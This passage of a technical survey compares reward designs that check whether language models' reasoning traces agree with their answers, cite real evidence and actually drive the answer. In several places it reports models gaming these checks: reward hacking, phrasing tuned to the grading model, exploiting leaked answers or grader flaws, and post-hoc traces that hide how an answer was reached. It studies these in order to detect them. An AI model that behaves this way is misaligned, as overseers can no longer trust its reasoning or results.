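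| Bonus proportional to likelihood | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Reference model answers again from the trace | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| Full GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

The headline gain at the hardest level is 6.7 percentage points, of which 4.6 come from removing the KL penalty and 2.1 from adding the bonus. The test has only 1,321 questions, so chance alone could produce much of a 2.1-point difference. There is stronger evidence that the bonus improves agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Removing the penalty raises consistency by 12.1 points, and adding the bonus raises it by another 12.4.

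The two variants in the middle of the table show that more agreement doesn't guarantee more accuracy. In one, the reference model writes a new answer from the trace, and the rollout earns a reward if that answer is correct. This produced the most consistent model, but its accuracy was no better than without any consistency reward, and lower at the hardest level. Chen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in sampling a new answer. The other variant, which rewards in proportion to likelihood, was slightly less accurate at the hardest level than using no consistency reward, perhaps because it made the model rely too much on an imperfect reference.

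In the version published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues add that the benefits carry over to language-only reasoning tasks. The 2025 version reports no human check of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The rise in consistency also doesn't measure how often the bonus goes to a trace that contradicts its answer.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related likelihood for a task in which the model must draw a box around an object that serves some purpose, such as holding soapy water. When training rewarded only the box, 15.8% of the boxes it newly corrected came with reasoning about a different object. The paper's score is the probability of the reference answer after the reasoning trace. It doesn't use the probability of the model's own answer because Welch and colleagues (2026) found that, after reasoning, this probability mainly reflects agreement with the trace and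 is a weak indicator of correctness. GRPO-CARE largely avoids this problem because it scores only correct rollouts.

Sun and colleagues add a second reward, which multiplies this score by the overlap between the model's box and the true one, minus 0.1. When used with only the overlap reward, it lowered the share of traces that named the right object from 83.7% to 83.1% on everyday requests. Together with a direct reward for the likelihood score, it raised the share to 86.6%. In this task, the model also needed a reward for reasoning towards the right object before a reward for agreement helped.

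### ACRE: shuffle the options and ask again

For multiple-choice questions, a trainer can test whether the reasoning matches the answer by making the model answer twice. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in a method called ACRE. The model first writes a reasoning trace and chooses an option. The program then rearranges the options and has the model choose again, given the same trace and the image or video. If the trace identifies an answer, the model should pick the same content under its new letter.

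The two choices determine a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong content | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong content | 0 |

Among correct rollouts, a stable choice gets only 0.1 more reward than an unstable one. ACRE also adds 0.2 for a correct response of 320 to 512 tokens, so length can count for twice as much as stability when every rollout in a group is correct.

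Compared with plain GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from one benchmark, MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues also compared bonus values on MMVU, which may have inflated that result. When they raised the 0.9 to 1, which removes the distinction between stable and unstable correct answers, accuracy on MMVU was still 64.5%. Breaking ties among correct answers therefore seems to explain little of the improvement. More of it may come from the credit given to a wrong answer when its trace leads to the right one on the second try.

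That fits the mismatches they observed. When an earlier model, Video-R1-7B, answered MMVU questions, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a correct answer. Mismatches were far more common among correct answers on the law exams in CLARITY, so how much an agreement check could help break ties depends heavily on the task.

The shuffle test and a judge that reads the traces give very different results for the same models. For the model before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini rated 82.3% of MMVU responses consistent, but only 31.4% of choices survived shuffling. Many traces end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", and the model then picks that letter, whatever option it now labels. On another benchmark, TempCompass, only 5.9% of choices survived, well below the 25% expected from random picking among four options. A failed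 shuffle can therefore result from the wording of the last sentence rather than a flaw in the argument before it.

After ACRE training, 74.6% of choices on MMVU stayed the same when the options were shuffled, compared with 49.8% after plain GRPO. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose much less, from 79.7% to 82.8%. Human experts who read 50 responses per benchmark found a similar change on MMVU, from 82% to 86%, a difference of two responses. Much of the improvement under shuffling may therefore come from the model learning to name an option's content instead of its letter. These comparisons don't give the shuffle test's error rate, because none of them pairs the test's result on a trace with a human judgment of the same trace. Generating the second answer added 24% to training time, less than a separate reader would add, because the model doesn't write its reasoning again.

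### Three traces that end in the right answer

Suppose the question about the annual report has four options, A to D, for the years 2017 to 2020. Three rollouts answer 2019, which is correct, after these traces:

- **Contradiction:** the income table shows a profit from 2018 onwards, so the first profitable year was 2018.
- **Restatement:** the question asks for the first profitable year, and the first profitable year was 2019.
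- **False observation:** the chairman's letter announces a first profit in 2019, so the first profitable year was 2019. The report contains no such letter.

The table shows the result one would expect from the rules of each check if it makes no reading errors.

| Check | Contradiction | Restatement | False observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on labels | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| CLARITY | Fails | Passes | Passes |
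| CORA | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| GRPO-CARE | Usually fails | Passes | Passes |
| ACRE | Depends on the model | Passes | Passes |

The contradiction exposes a weakness of GRPO-CARE and ACRE, which both give the source to the model that reads the trace. That model can ignore the trace and work out the answer from the income table. If it does, the reference model in GRPO-CARE may still give 2019 a high probability, and the model in ACRE may choose 2019 again after the shuffle and earn the full bonus. A stricter test hides the question, so the answer has to come from the trace.

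The restatement passes because the conclusion it names matches the answer. Cao and colleagues define a trace without substantive evidence as inconsistent, but their instructions to GPT-5 compare only the conclusion with the answer, so the classifier has probably learned the looser rule. CLARITY's first stage discourages such traces by rewarding discussion of each option, but the second stage drops that requirement. In ACRE, the same restatement would probably fail if it ended with "option C" instead of the year.

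The false observation passes every check. The gate, CLARITY and CORA never compare the trace with the annual report. GRPO-CARE and ACRE give the report to a model, but they measure only how likely that model is to give the right answer, and an invented letter that points to 2019 raises that likelihood.

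## How can a check tell whether the cited evidence is in the source?

A source check compares the stated evidence with its supposed source, here the annual report, so it can catch the invented chairman's letter. The simplest version searches the report for the quoted words and fails the rollout if they aren't there. This takes almost no compute, but it works only on exact quotations. Most reasoning traces paraphrase or combine figures from several places, so the search would reject accurate summaries along with inventions. It would also accept a real sentence about record sales as evidence of when the company first made a profit.

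### Scoring whether a claim follows from a passage

The entailment test that CORA applies to a trace and its answer can also compare a source passage with a claim. The passage "The company lost €3 million in 2018 and earned €2 million in 2019" entails "The company made a profit in 2019" and contradicts "The company lost money in 2019". It is neutral towards "The company hired more staff in 2019" because it neither supports that claim nor rules it out. Researchers train entailment models on large collections of sentence pairs labeled with these three cases. Given a new pair, a model assigns a probability to each case.

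Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, turn these probabilities into an evidence score. For a passage $p$ and a piece of reasoning $r$, the score is

$$\Delta(p, r) = P(\text{entail} \mid p, r) - P(\text{contradict} \mid p, r).$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the model assigns 90% to entailment, 8% to neutral and 2% to contradiction, the score is 0.88. A passage unrelated to the reasoning gets a score near 0.

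Entailment models handle short passages best. Putting a long hospital record into one passage can exceed the model's length limit and make the relevant finding harder to detect. EvidenceRL therefore builds several passages, each joining the patient's main complaint and recent history to one other section, such as the physical exam or an imaging report. The program scores the reasoning against each passage and keeps the score furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. This rule finds the strongest support wherever it is, but it can hide a conflict. If one section scores 0.90 and another −0.85, the result is 0.90.

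### EvidenceRL on heart patients and bar exams

In the cardiac task, a model reads an intensive-care patient's record without the diagnostic summaries and lists five diagnoses, with reasoning for each. Tamo and colleagues used 3,700 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. The legal task has 954 training and 173 test questions from the US bar exam. Each question has four options and a legal passage that supports the correct one. For the legal task, the program scores every sentence of the reasoning against that passage and averages the results.

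A response earns up to 1 point for the required format, up to 1 for correctness and up to 2 for grounding. The program rescales the evidence score to between 0 and 1 before applying the grounding weight. In the cardiac task, correctness is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match one on record. Since the grounding score varies continuously, eight equally correct rollouts will rarely earn the same reward. With these weights, a wrong answer with well-supported reasoning can outscore a right answer without support, unless training treats grounding as a constraint instead of a bonus.

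Tamo and colleagues call a correct prediction evidence-based if its score is above 0.5. Their "faithfulness" is the share of correct predictions that are evidence-based, so it measures support in the source, not what produced the answer. The table gives results before and after training for some of the Llama and Gemma models they tested. Correctness means accuracy in law and an F1 score for the top three diagnoses in cardiology.

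| Task and model | Correctness | Correct and evidence-based | "Faithfulness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac, Llama 3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 31.8% → 61.6% | 72.5% → 87.5% |
| Cardiac, Llama 8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 27.4% → 55.3% | 56.6% → 76.1% |
| Cardiac, Gemma 12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 56.3% → 65.9% |
| Legal, Llama 8B | 57.3 → 60.7 | 18.8% → 41.0% | 32.8% → 67.6% |
| Legal, Gemma 12B | 60.7 → 60.7 | 22.2% → 37.6% | 36.6% → 62.0% |

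In the last row, accuracy stayed the same and more of the correct answers had support, which is what one would hope for from a tie-breaker. The legal test is small, though, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

To separate the grounding reward's effect from that of the other training rewards, Tamo and colleagues also trained three cardiac models on correctness and format alone. In the smallest Llama model, this raised the average evidence score from 0.45 to 0.56, and adding the grounding reward raised it to 0.77. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from rewarding grounding. The grounding reward also lowered that model's F1 score from 57.5 to 54.5, and two Gemma models lost 2.9 and 4.9 points. The paper's claim that grounding improves "without sacrificing task accuracy" holds in comparison with the untrained models, but not with the models trained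 on correctness and format alone.

The entailment model that supplied the cardiac reward was also used to measure the results. When Tamo and colleagues rescored the five trained models with a general-purpose entailment model, the share of evidence-based predictions still rose in every case, but by 1 to 16 points instead of 5 to 30. They attribute the difference to the general-purpose model's lack of medical training. Some of it may instead come from the trained models learning phrasing that the original entailment model scores higher.

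Entailment scores can also be wrong about individual traces. One patient's record included a troponin level of 4.67, a sign of damaged heart muscle. A trace from the EvidenceRL model cited this value and a narrowed artery, and scored 0.93. A trace from a model trained on worked examples cited the same value and a real stress test to support a correct diagnosis of a heart attack, but it scored −0.35.

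Tamo and colleagues describe the overall change as a shift towards "genuine use of the clinical evidence". The score can't show that the model uses the evidence, because it only compares two texts. Showing that would require an intervention, such as removing regions of an image and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Rewarding the links in a search

Many models now look for their own evidence. They write down a thought, send a query to a search engine, read the results and repeat until they can answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) score three links in this process: whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether the thought after a search properly uses the retrieved text, and whether the answer follows from the last thought. The second score is a source check, and the third is an agreement check.

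Search-R1, an existing search model trained on outcome rewards, often did not base its thoughts on the text it retrieved. On HotpotQA, a judge accepted 82% of its queries but only 56% of the thoughts that followed a search. A variant with an extra reward for correct format answered slightly more questions correctly across seven datasets (43.6% against 43.1%), but the share of thoughts that used the retrieved text fell from 60.8% to 36.3%. The variant often went straight to its next query without discussing what it had found.

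Xu and colleagues' own method, VERITAS, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.05 for the source link and 0.02 for the answer link. It gives no reward for the query link, which was already strong. Calling a large commercial judge throughout training would be slow and expensive, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of the judge's verdicts. The smaller model's verdicts matched a researcher's labels on 91 of 100 examples.

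The first check of the answer link used an entailment model, which often rejected coherent reasoning because the answers were bare names or dates rather than full sentences. Its replacement searches for the answer's words in the last thought. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

| Reward | Correct answers | Source link | Answer link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
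| Plus source link | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Plus answer link | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Plus both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

Rewarding the source link improved the answer link as much as rewarding the answer link directly. Three repeat runs with the source reward gave between 44.2% and 44.6% correct answers, so the small gain in accuracy seems stable. The source-link figures are less reliable, because the same 14-billion-parameter model supplied both the reward and the scores. They also varied by dataset, rising from 76% to 93% on one and staying at 35% on another.

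When the source reward applied from the first step of training, the source link reached 76.6%, but correct answers fell to 43.3%. Xu and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, in which the model settles on safe, well-grounded reasoning before it has explored better ways to search. They therefore rewarded only correct answers for one pass through the data, then phased in the bonuses over the next half pass. Raising either bonus's weight above 0.05 also hurt performance.

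These experiments used PPO, so they don't show how a source reward behaves when a GRPO group is tied.

### Checking against a list of known evidence

Some datasets list the passages that a question requires. A program can then compare the model's evidence with the list, with no need for an entailment model. *ViBES* (Ganguly, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that answers questions from a collection of images and texts by retrieving records, opening them and cropping images. With $S$ for the records the agent has seen and $G$ for the known supporting records that its search can return, the reward is

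$$R = \text{F1}(\text{answer}) + 0.5\,\frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The first term measures word overlap with the reference answer. The second is recall, the share of known evidence that the agent found. If a question has two supporting records, a perfect answer gets a reward of 1.5 when the agent found both and 1.25 when it found only one, so recall can break ties between equally correct rollouts.

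The eight-billion-parameter ViBES agent was on average 13.6 points more accurate than a model that answered from a single retrieval, and its recall of the known evidence was 20.2 points higher. The reward explains only part of these gains, because an untrained agent with the same tools achieved about half of the accuracy gain by searching repeatedly. Depending on the dataset, reinforcement learning added between 0.5 and 9.4 points to an agent that had learned from successful examples.

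The recall term counts the records an agent has seen, whether or not its answer uses them. It also doesn't penalize extra searches, and Ganguly and colleagues report that the agent keeps calling tools after it has all the evidence. The agent processes 10 to 19 times as many prompt tokens per question as a single retrieval does.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, use the list to decide which parts of a trace deserve credit. A 70-billion-parameter verifier checks each sentence and sets $V$ to 1 if the sentence relies only on the listed evidence and to 0 if it doesn't. The program then multiplies the rollout's advantage $A$, for the tokens in that sentence, by

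$$M = \begin{cases} V + \alpha(1-V) & \text{if } A > 0,\\ (1-V) + \alpha V & \text{if } A \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The best results came with $\alpha = 0$, which makes only supported sentences more likely when a rollout's advantage is positive and only unsupported sentences less likely when it is negative. A sound first step therefore doesn't become less likely because of a later mistake.

Gui and colleagues' method raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5% in a seven-billion-parameter model trained on questions that require several documents, while ordinary GRPO barely changed it. Their method also includes a second reward that favors "I don't know" over a wrong answer. Across three datasets, the full method gave about as many correct answers as GRPO (82.4% against 82.8%) and about half as many wrong ones (7.3% against 14.4%). With step credit but not the second reward, correct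 answers fell to 77.8%.

FaithRL can't break a tie among correct answers because it multiplies the advantage, which is zero in a tied group. It helps only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, where it stops an invented sentence from getting credit for a correct answer.

### Rewarding evidence for making the answer more likely

The value of a passage can depend on what else the model has found, but a list of known evidence only marks each passage as relevant or not. Gao and Marttinen (2026) propose evidence-state rewards in *MAVEN*. As their model reads a long text, it keeps a set of evidence. It can add a passage, drop one, link two by explaining how they fit together, or answer.

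A separate, frozen model with four billion parameters then sees the question and the evidence set, but not the full text. The program measures how surprising this model finds the correct answer. Write $\ell(E)$ for the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the evidence set $E$. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, the value of the set is

$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(\varnothing) - \ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}.$$

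The value of evidence is 0 if it doesn't help, near 1 if it makes the answer almost certain, and negative if it is misleading.

The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in value, so it is positive for a distractor and negative for a useful passage. The reward for adding a passage depends 60% on the immediate change in value and 40% on how much value the final set would lose without that passage. The reward includes this hindsight term because a fact can be useless until the model finds a second one, and the immediate change alone would then give all the credit to the passage added last.

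The reward for linking passages $i$ and $j$ is the positive part of

$$V(E) - V(E \setminus i) - V(E \setminus j) + V(E \setminus \{i,j\}),$$

where $E \setminus i$ is the final set without passage $i$. If each passage is worthless alone and the pair is worth 0.8, the link earns 0.8. If they are duplicates, each worth 0.8 alone, the sum is −0.8 and the link earns nothing.

The program computes advantages separately for each type of action and applies them only to the tokens of that action. The model can therefore still learn which passages to keep from a group whose answers are all correct.

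Gao and Marttinen compared this with a reward for overlap with the annotated evidence. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% after training on outcome rewards and 40.1% with the overlap reward. Adding MAVEN's actions and a prompt to explore raised the overlap version's score only to 40.3%, while MAVEN reached 43.5%. Two other models showed the same pattern. When Gao and Marttinen removed the reward for dropping evidence, the model kept more distractors than with any other variant they tried.

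### Two correct answers from one report

Suppose the annual report contains the sentence "The company lost €3 million in 2018 and earned €2 million in 2019, its first profit" and, elsewhere, "Sales reached a record in 2019". One rollout quotes the first sentence, another quotes the second, and both give 2019 as the first profitable year. Annotators have listed only the first sentence as evidence. For illustration, the numbers below are calculated as if an entailment model scored a supported sentence 0.95 and an unrelated one 0.

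| Check | Quotes the deciding sentence | Quotes record sales |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the quoted words | Passes | Passes |
| Entailment by the whole report | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entailment by the listed sentence | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| VERITAS source link | Passes | Depends on the judge |
| ViBES recall | 1 | 1 |
| FaithRL, 7 of 8 correct | +0.38 throughout | 0 for the quotation, +0.38 for the conclusion |
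| MAVEN, adding the quotation | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Checking each sentence against the whole report doesn't reveal that the quotation is irrelevant. The report supports both sentences, since sales reached a record and 2019 was the first profitable year, but it doesn't support the inference from one to the other. EvidenceRL's legal version would detect the problem because it compares the reasoning with only the deciding passage, which doesn't mention sales. If eight correct rollouts split evenly between these two traces, the better ones would get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A trainer without annotations of the deciding passage could instead check whether the quoted sentence alone entails the answer.

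ViBES does not distinguish the two agents because both had the report in front of them. For MAVEN, suppose the frozen model gives the right year a probability of 14% without evidence, 90% with the deciding sentence and 30% with the sales sentence, which at least mentions 2019. The values for the two sentences are then about 0.95 and 0.40. MAVEN caps the immediate gain at 0.3, so both quotations receive the same reward for it and differ only in the hindsight term.

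An entailment model may give the invented chairman's letter a high score, because the model compares content without checking where it came from. The letter announces a first profit in 2019, and the real income figures entail that a first profit occurred that year. A trainer therefore needs the plain word search as well.

### Missed evidence and noisy scores

Evidence lists take a lot of work and computation to make, and they are often incomplete. FaithRL relies on a dataset that already breaks each question into smaller questions with answers, and a 70-billion-parameter model rewrites these as statements of evidence. Running the verifier during training adds 13.7% to the GPU hours. Gui and colleagues also assume that each question has exactly one set of evidence, whereas Ganguly and colleagues accept that their lists may omit records that support the answer.

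An omission from the annotators' list, like a classifier's false alarm, does the most damage in a group that would otherwise tie. Suppose the report and a separate press release both state the first profit, but annotators listed only the report. All eight rollouts answer correctly, seven citing the report and one citing the press release. Under the ViBES reward, the one citing the press release gets an advantage of −2.65, even though its evidence is valid. The effect is milder under FaithRL, where an unlisted sentence in a correct rollout gets neither credit nor a penalty in a mixed group.

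Noise in an entailment score has a similar effect. If four correct traces score 0.93 and four score 0.91, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as for the honest and irrelevant quotations above. ViBES limits this effect by never dividing by less than 0.1.

MAVEN would give credit for the press release, whether or not anyone listed it, because the press release makes the right answer more likely. It gives some credit for the sentence about record sales for the same reason.

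## How can a check tell whether the answer depended on the evidence?

Suppose the company in the annual report is famous, and the model learned from its original training text that the company's first profit came in 2019. The model settles on that year as soon as it processes the question, then writes that the income table shows a loss in 2018 and a profit in 2019, and answers 2019. The rollout passes every agreement check and source check because the figures are real and the conclusion matches the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer without the report.

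A dependence check changes something the answer may rely on and looks at whether the answer changes too. A trainer can shorten or replace the reasoning trace to test whether the answer relied on what the model wrote, or alter the report to test whether it relied on the source. The two tests can give different results. If a model reads the income table, picks 2019 immediately and writes its explanation afterwards, the answer depends on the report but not on the trace.

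### Cutting the trace short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, the study of 40 tasks mentioned earlier, measures reliance on the trace with a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Take a question $q$, a trace of $T$ tokens and the model's answer $y$. The program keeps only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, forces the model to answer, and records the probability $p_k$ that it gives to $y$. With the whole trace, this probability is $p_T$. Then

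$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli($p$) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, here the event that the model gives this answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms.

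For the famous company, suppose the model gives 2019 a probability of 0.90 from the start and 0.95 at the end. Each cut then contributes about 0.007, so CIR is close to zero. For an obscure company, suppose the probability stays at 0.30 until the model quotes the income table in the trace, then jumps to 0.95. Each cut before the quotation contributes about 0.37.

Because CIR averages over positions, it also depends on where the evidence appears. CIR is about 0.07 if the trace quotes the table a fifth of the way through, and about 0.33 if it does so nine-tenths of the way through. Both answers rely on the same quotation, but in a group of equally correct rollouts, a CIR reward would favor the one with more preliminaries before the quotation.

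### Hiding the question from the reader

A trace can influence the answer and still be too vague for anyone else to follow. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A program deletes the model's answer from the trace wherever the exact text occurs, leaving $t'$. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then works out an answer from $t'$ twice, once with the question ($v_{\text{with}}$) and once without it ($v_{\text{without}}$). SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ:

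$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}[v_{\text{with}} = v_{\text{without}}].$$

If the trace contains everything the verifier needs, the question adds nothing and the two answers agree. Hiding the question also prevents the verifier from solving the problem itself, which the readers in GRPO-CARE and ACRE can do.

As printed, the formula compares the verifier's answers only with each other. If a trace argues for 2018 and the model answers 2019, the verifier may conclude 2018 both times, and the response gets full marks despite the contradiction. Deleting the answer can also damage good evidence. In "The company lost €3 million in 2018 and earned €2 million in 2019", it removes the year that the quotation establishes. This damage matters less for puzzles and calculations, where a trace can show the working without stating the result.

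Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a trace can score 1 without including every necessary step. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier made little difference to the scores, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets.

### Forty tasks under an outcome reward

The 40 tasks come from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles and exercises. Yu and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each task with GRPO and an outcome reward, using eight rollouts per question. CIR fell in 19 tasks and SR fell in 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the trace short barely changed the answer in those tasks.

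In extreme cases, there was no reasoning left to cut. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the number puzzle futoshiki, ended up copying the words "reasoning process here" from the instructions instead of writing any reasoning.

The model didn't need its traces for these tasks. Training with reasoning gave a final accuracy 5.3 points lower on average than training to answer directly where both measures ended below 0.15, but 18 points higher where either measure ended high.

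Scores that started low usually stayed low, and only tasks whose accuracy rose by more than 50 points improved reliably on both measures. Unlike most of the puzzles, the hardest level of MATH improved on both, with CIR rising from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. An outcome reward seems to strengthen the link between trace and answer when the model can't find the answer without the trace.

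### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Yu and colleagues then added each measure to the outcome reward, giving $r + \beta\,\text{CIR}$ in some runs and $r + \alpha\,\text{SR}$ in others. To save computation, they cut the trace at every tenth of its length for CIR and sampled only four rollouts per question for SR. Weights of 1 worked best. Both measures rose, and final accuracy was close to that of ordinary training.

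Rewarding either measure generally also raised the other, which is better evidence than a rise in the rewarded score alone. Three more CIR runs, with a weight of 0.8, also ended near the baseline's accuracy, although the baseline learned faster at first. The cost of calling the verifier prevented similar repeats for SR.

A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, because the verifier would then have the question even when the program withheld it. A stricter measure, SR–, removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. Traces from the reward-trained models still improved on SR–, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

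The new traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but these were not always sound, and an answer can depend entirely on a trace that makes no sense. In a task on transforming matrices, a model trained with the CIR reward wrote out each intermediate matrix, while the ordinary model only listed the operations. Another task was to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The CIR-trained model filled two lists with unexplained numbers such as 992, 210 and 689, and answered 557. The SR-trained model answered −1.

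Both measures also tend to be higher for longer traces. Among the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation with length was 0.70 for CIR and 0.59 for SR. This may simply reflect fuller reasoning, but it gives a model another way to raise the reward.

Demonstrations improved accuracy more. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate traces by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without training it on the final answers. After 64 demonstrations and the usual reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Without demonstrations, CIR fell to about 0.05. Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without demonstrations and reached 50% to 63% in the runs with the most demonstrations. The CIR and SR rewards need no expert traces, but they can't supply a method for solving a task when the model lacks one.

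### When the cut itself changes the answer

A shortened trace lacks some of the evidence, but it is also an unusual input, and the model may react to that alone. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The model read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. In one experiment, they trained it with GRPO and the reward

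$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep}),$$

where dep is 1 if the complete trace leads to a different decision from a truncated one, and 0 otherwise. In a group of correct rollouts, this gives 1.3 to those that depend on the rest of the trace and 1 to the others, so it can break ties. But training did not increase dependence. Decision quality stayed about the same too, and varied more between repeat runs than between rewards.

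The model's behavior without a trace explains much of this failure. When it answered directly, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. Cutting a trace short made it more likely to speak, whatever the trace contained. When Mendi and Bent replaced the removed reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than with plain truncation. Keeping the first half of the real trace brought decisions closer to the original ones, so the content had a modest influence. A reward based on plain truncation can therefore encourage a model to rely on the presence of a trace rather than its content.

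CIR has no filler control, so the same effect may explain part of its rise in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. That effect can't easily explain the accompanying rise in SR, which a separate model measures by reading the trace. Inserting text disturbs the format less than cutting text does. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint into the reasoning of three open models and measures how often an expected item disappears from the response. It uses 100 samples for each of 50 questions.

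The check can also miss good reasoning on easy questions. When there are only two options, truncating the trace changes a correct decision only if it makes the decision wrong. A model that can still answer correctly from half the trace therefore gets no bonus, however good its reasoning is.

Checks that look for early certainty have the same problem. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) force the model to answer after each reasoning step and measure how concentrated its probabilities are on a few next tokens. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes only because of a hint in the question or a flaw in the grading program. Certainty tended to be high from the first steps for shortcut answers, while it grew more gradually in ordinary reasoning.

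A judge that reads a model's reasoning can miss shortcuts that are visible in the model's probabilities. In one test, each mathematics problem's index number was also its correct answer, and the model had learned during training to use it. For a three-billion-parameter model, the certainty check detected these shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o reading the traces. On programming questions with a similar leak, the scores were 0.75 and 0.38.

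But Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems, where early certainty is suspicious. On an easy problem, a model may be certain early because it knows how to solve it. When every answer in a group is correct, the problem is usually easy for the model, so early certainty is a less reliable warning.

### Altering the source

A trainer can test whether an answer came from a document by removing the sentences the answer cites. *SelfCite* (2025) builds a reward from two measurements. The first is how much less likely the model's statement becomes when the cited sentences are removed, which tests whether they were necessary. The second is how likely the statement remains when only those sentences are left, which tests whether they were sufficient.

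The necessity test can reject valid evidence from the annual report. If the income table and the summary both mention the first profit, removing one leaves the other, and the answer 2019 stays just as likely. The sufficiency test still gives credit because either passage is enough on its own.

When the evidence is a picture, a trainer can change it so that a different answer becomes correct. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 687 pairs of images that share a question but have different answers, for instance because an object to be counted was added. Its collapse rate is the share of pairs in which a model gives the same answer for both images, counting only pairs in which it gets at least one right.

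| Model | Both images correct | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |

Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate but gets fewer than half of the pairs right. Its answers usually change with the picture, but often to something wrong. Blank answers don't count as collapses, so a model that sometimes fails to respond can have a misleadingly low rate. The test also included five models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning and image tools such as zooming. Their collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%, at best a moderate improvement on the original.

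Zhu and colleagues also explore a training reward based on how far the model's output probabilities shift when the relevant region of the image is masked. *CFPO* (2026) adds a similar term to the GRPO objective, outside the comparison between rollouts, so it still has an effect when all the rewards tie. However, a large shift may not mean that the answer depended on the evidence, because masking any part of an image can disturb a model.

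### Evidence-RL: comparing the loss of different regions

*Evidence-RL* (2026), a different method from the EvidenceRL of Tamo and colleagues, addresses this ambiguity by comparing the effect of hiding the evidence with the effect of hiding other parts of the same image. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a box around an object relevant to the question from the annotations of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It then picks three other regions of the same area that hardly overlap the box.
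2. The vision-language model converts the image into a grid of vectors called visual tokens. To hide a region, the program replaces its tokens with the average of the neighboring ones.
3. For each region $\Omega$, the program measures how much less likely the answer $y$ becomes when the region is hidden:

$$s(\Omega) = \log\frac{P(y \mid q, I)}{P(y \mid q, I_{-\Omega})},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, $I$ the whole image and $I_{-\Omega}$ the image with the region hidden.

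4. The evidence margin compares the drop for the evidence region with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the drops for the other three:

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{s(\Omega^{\text{ev}}) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right).$$

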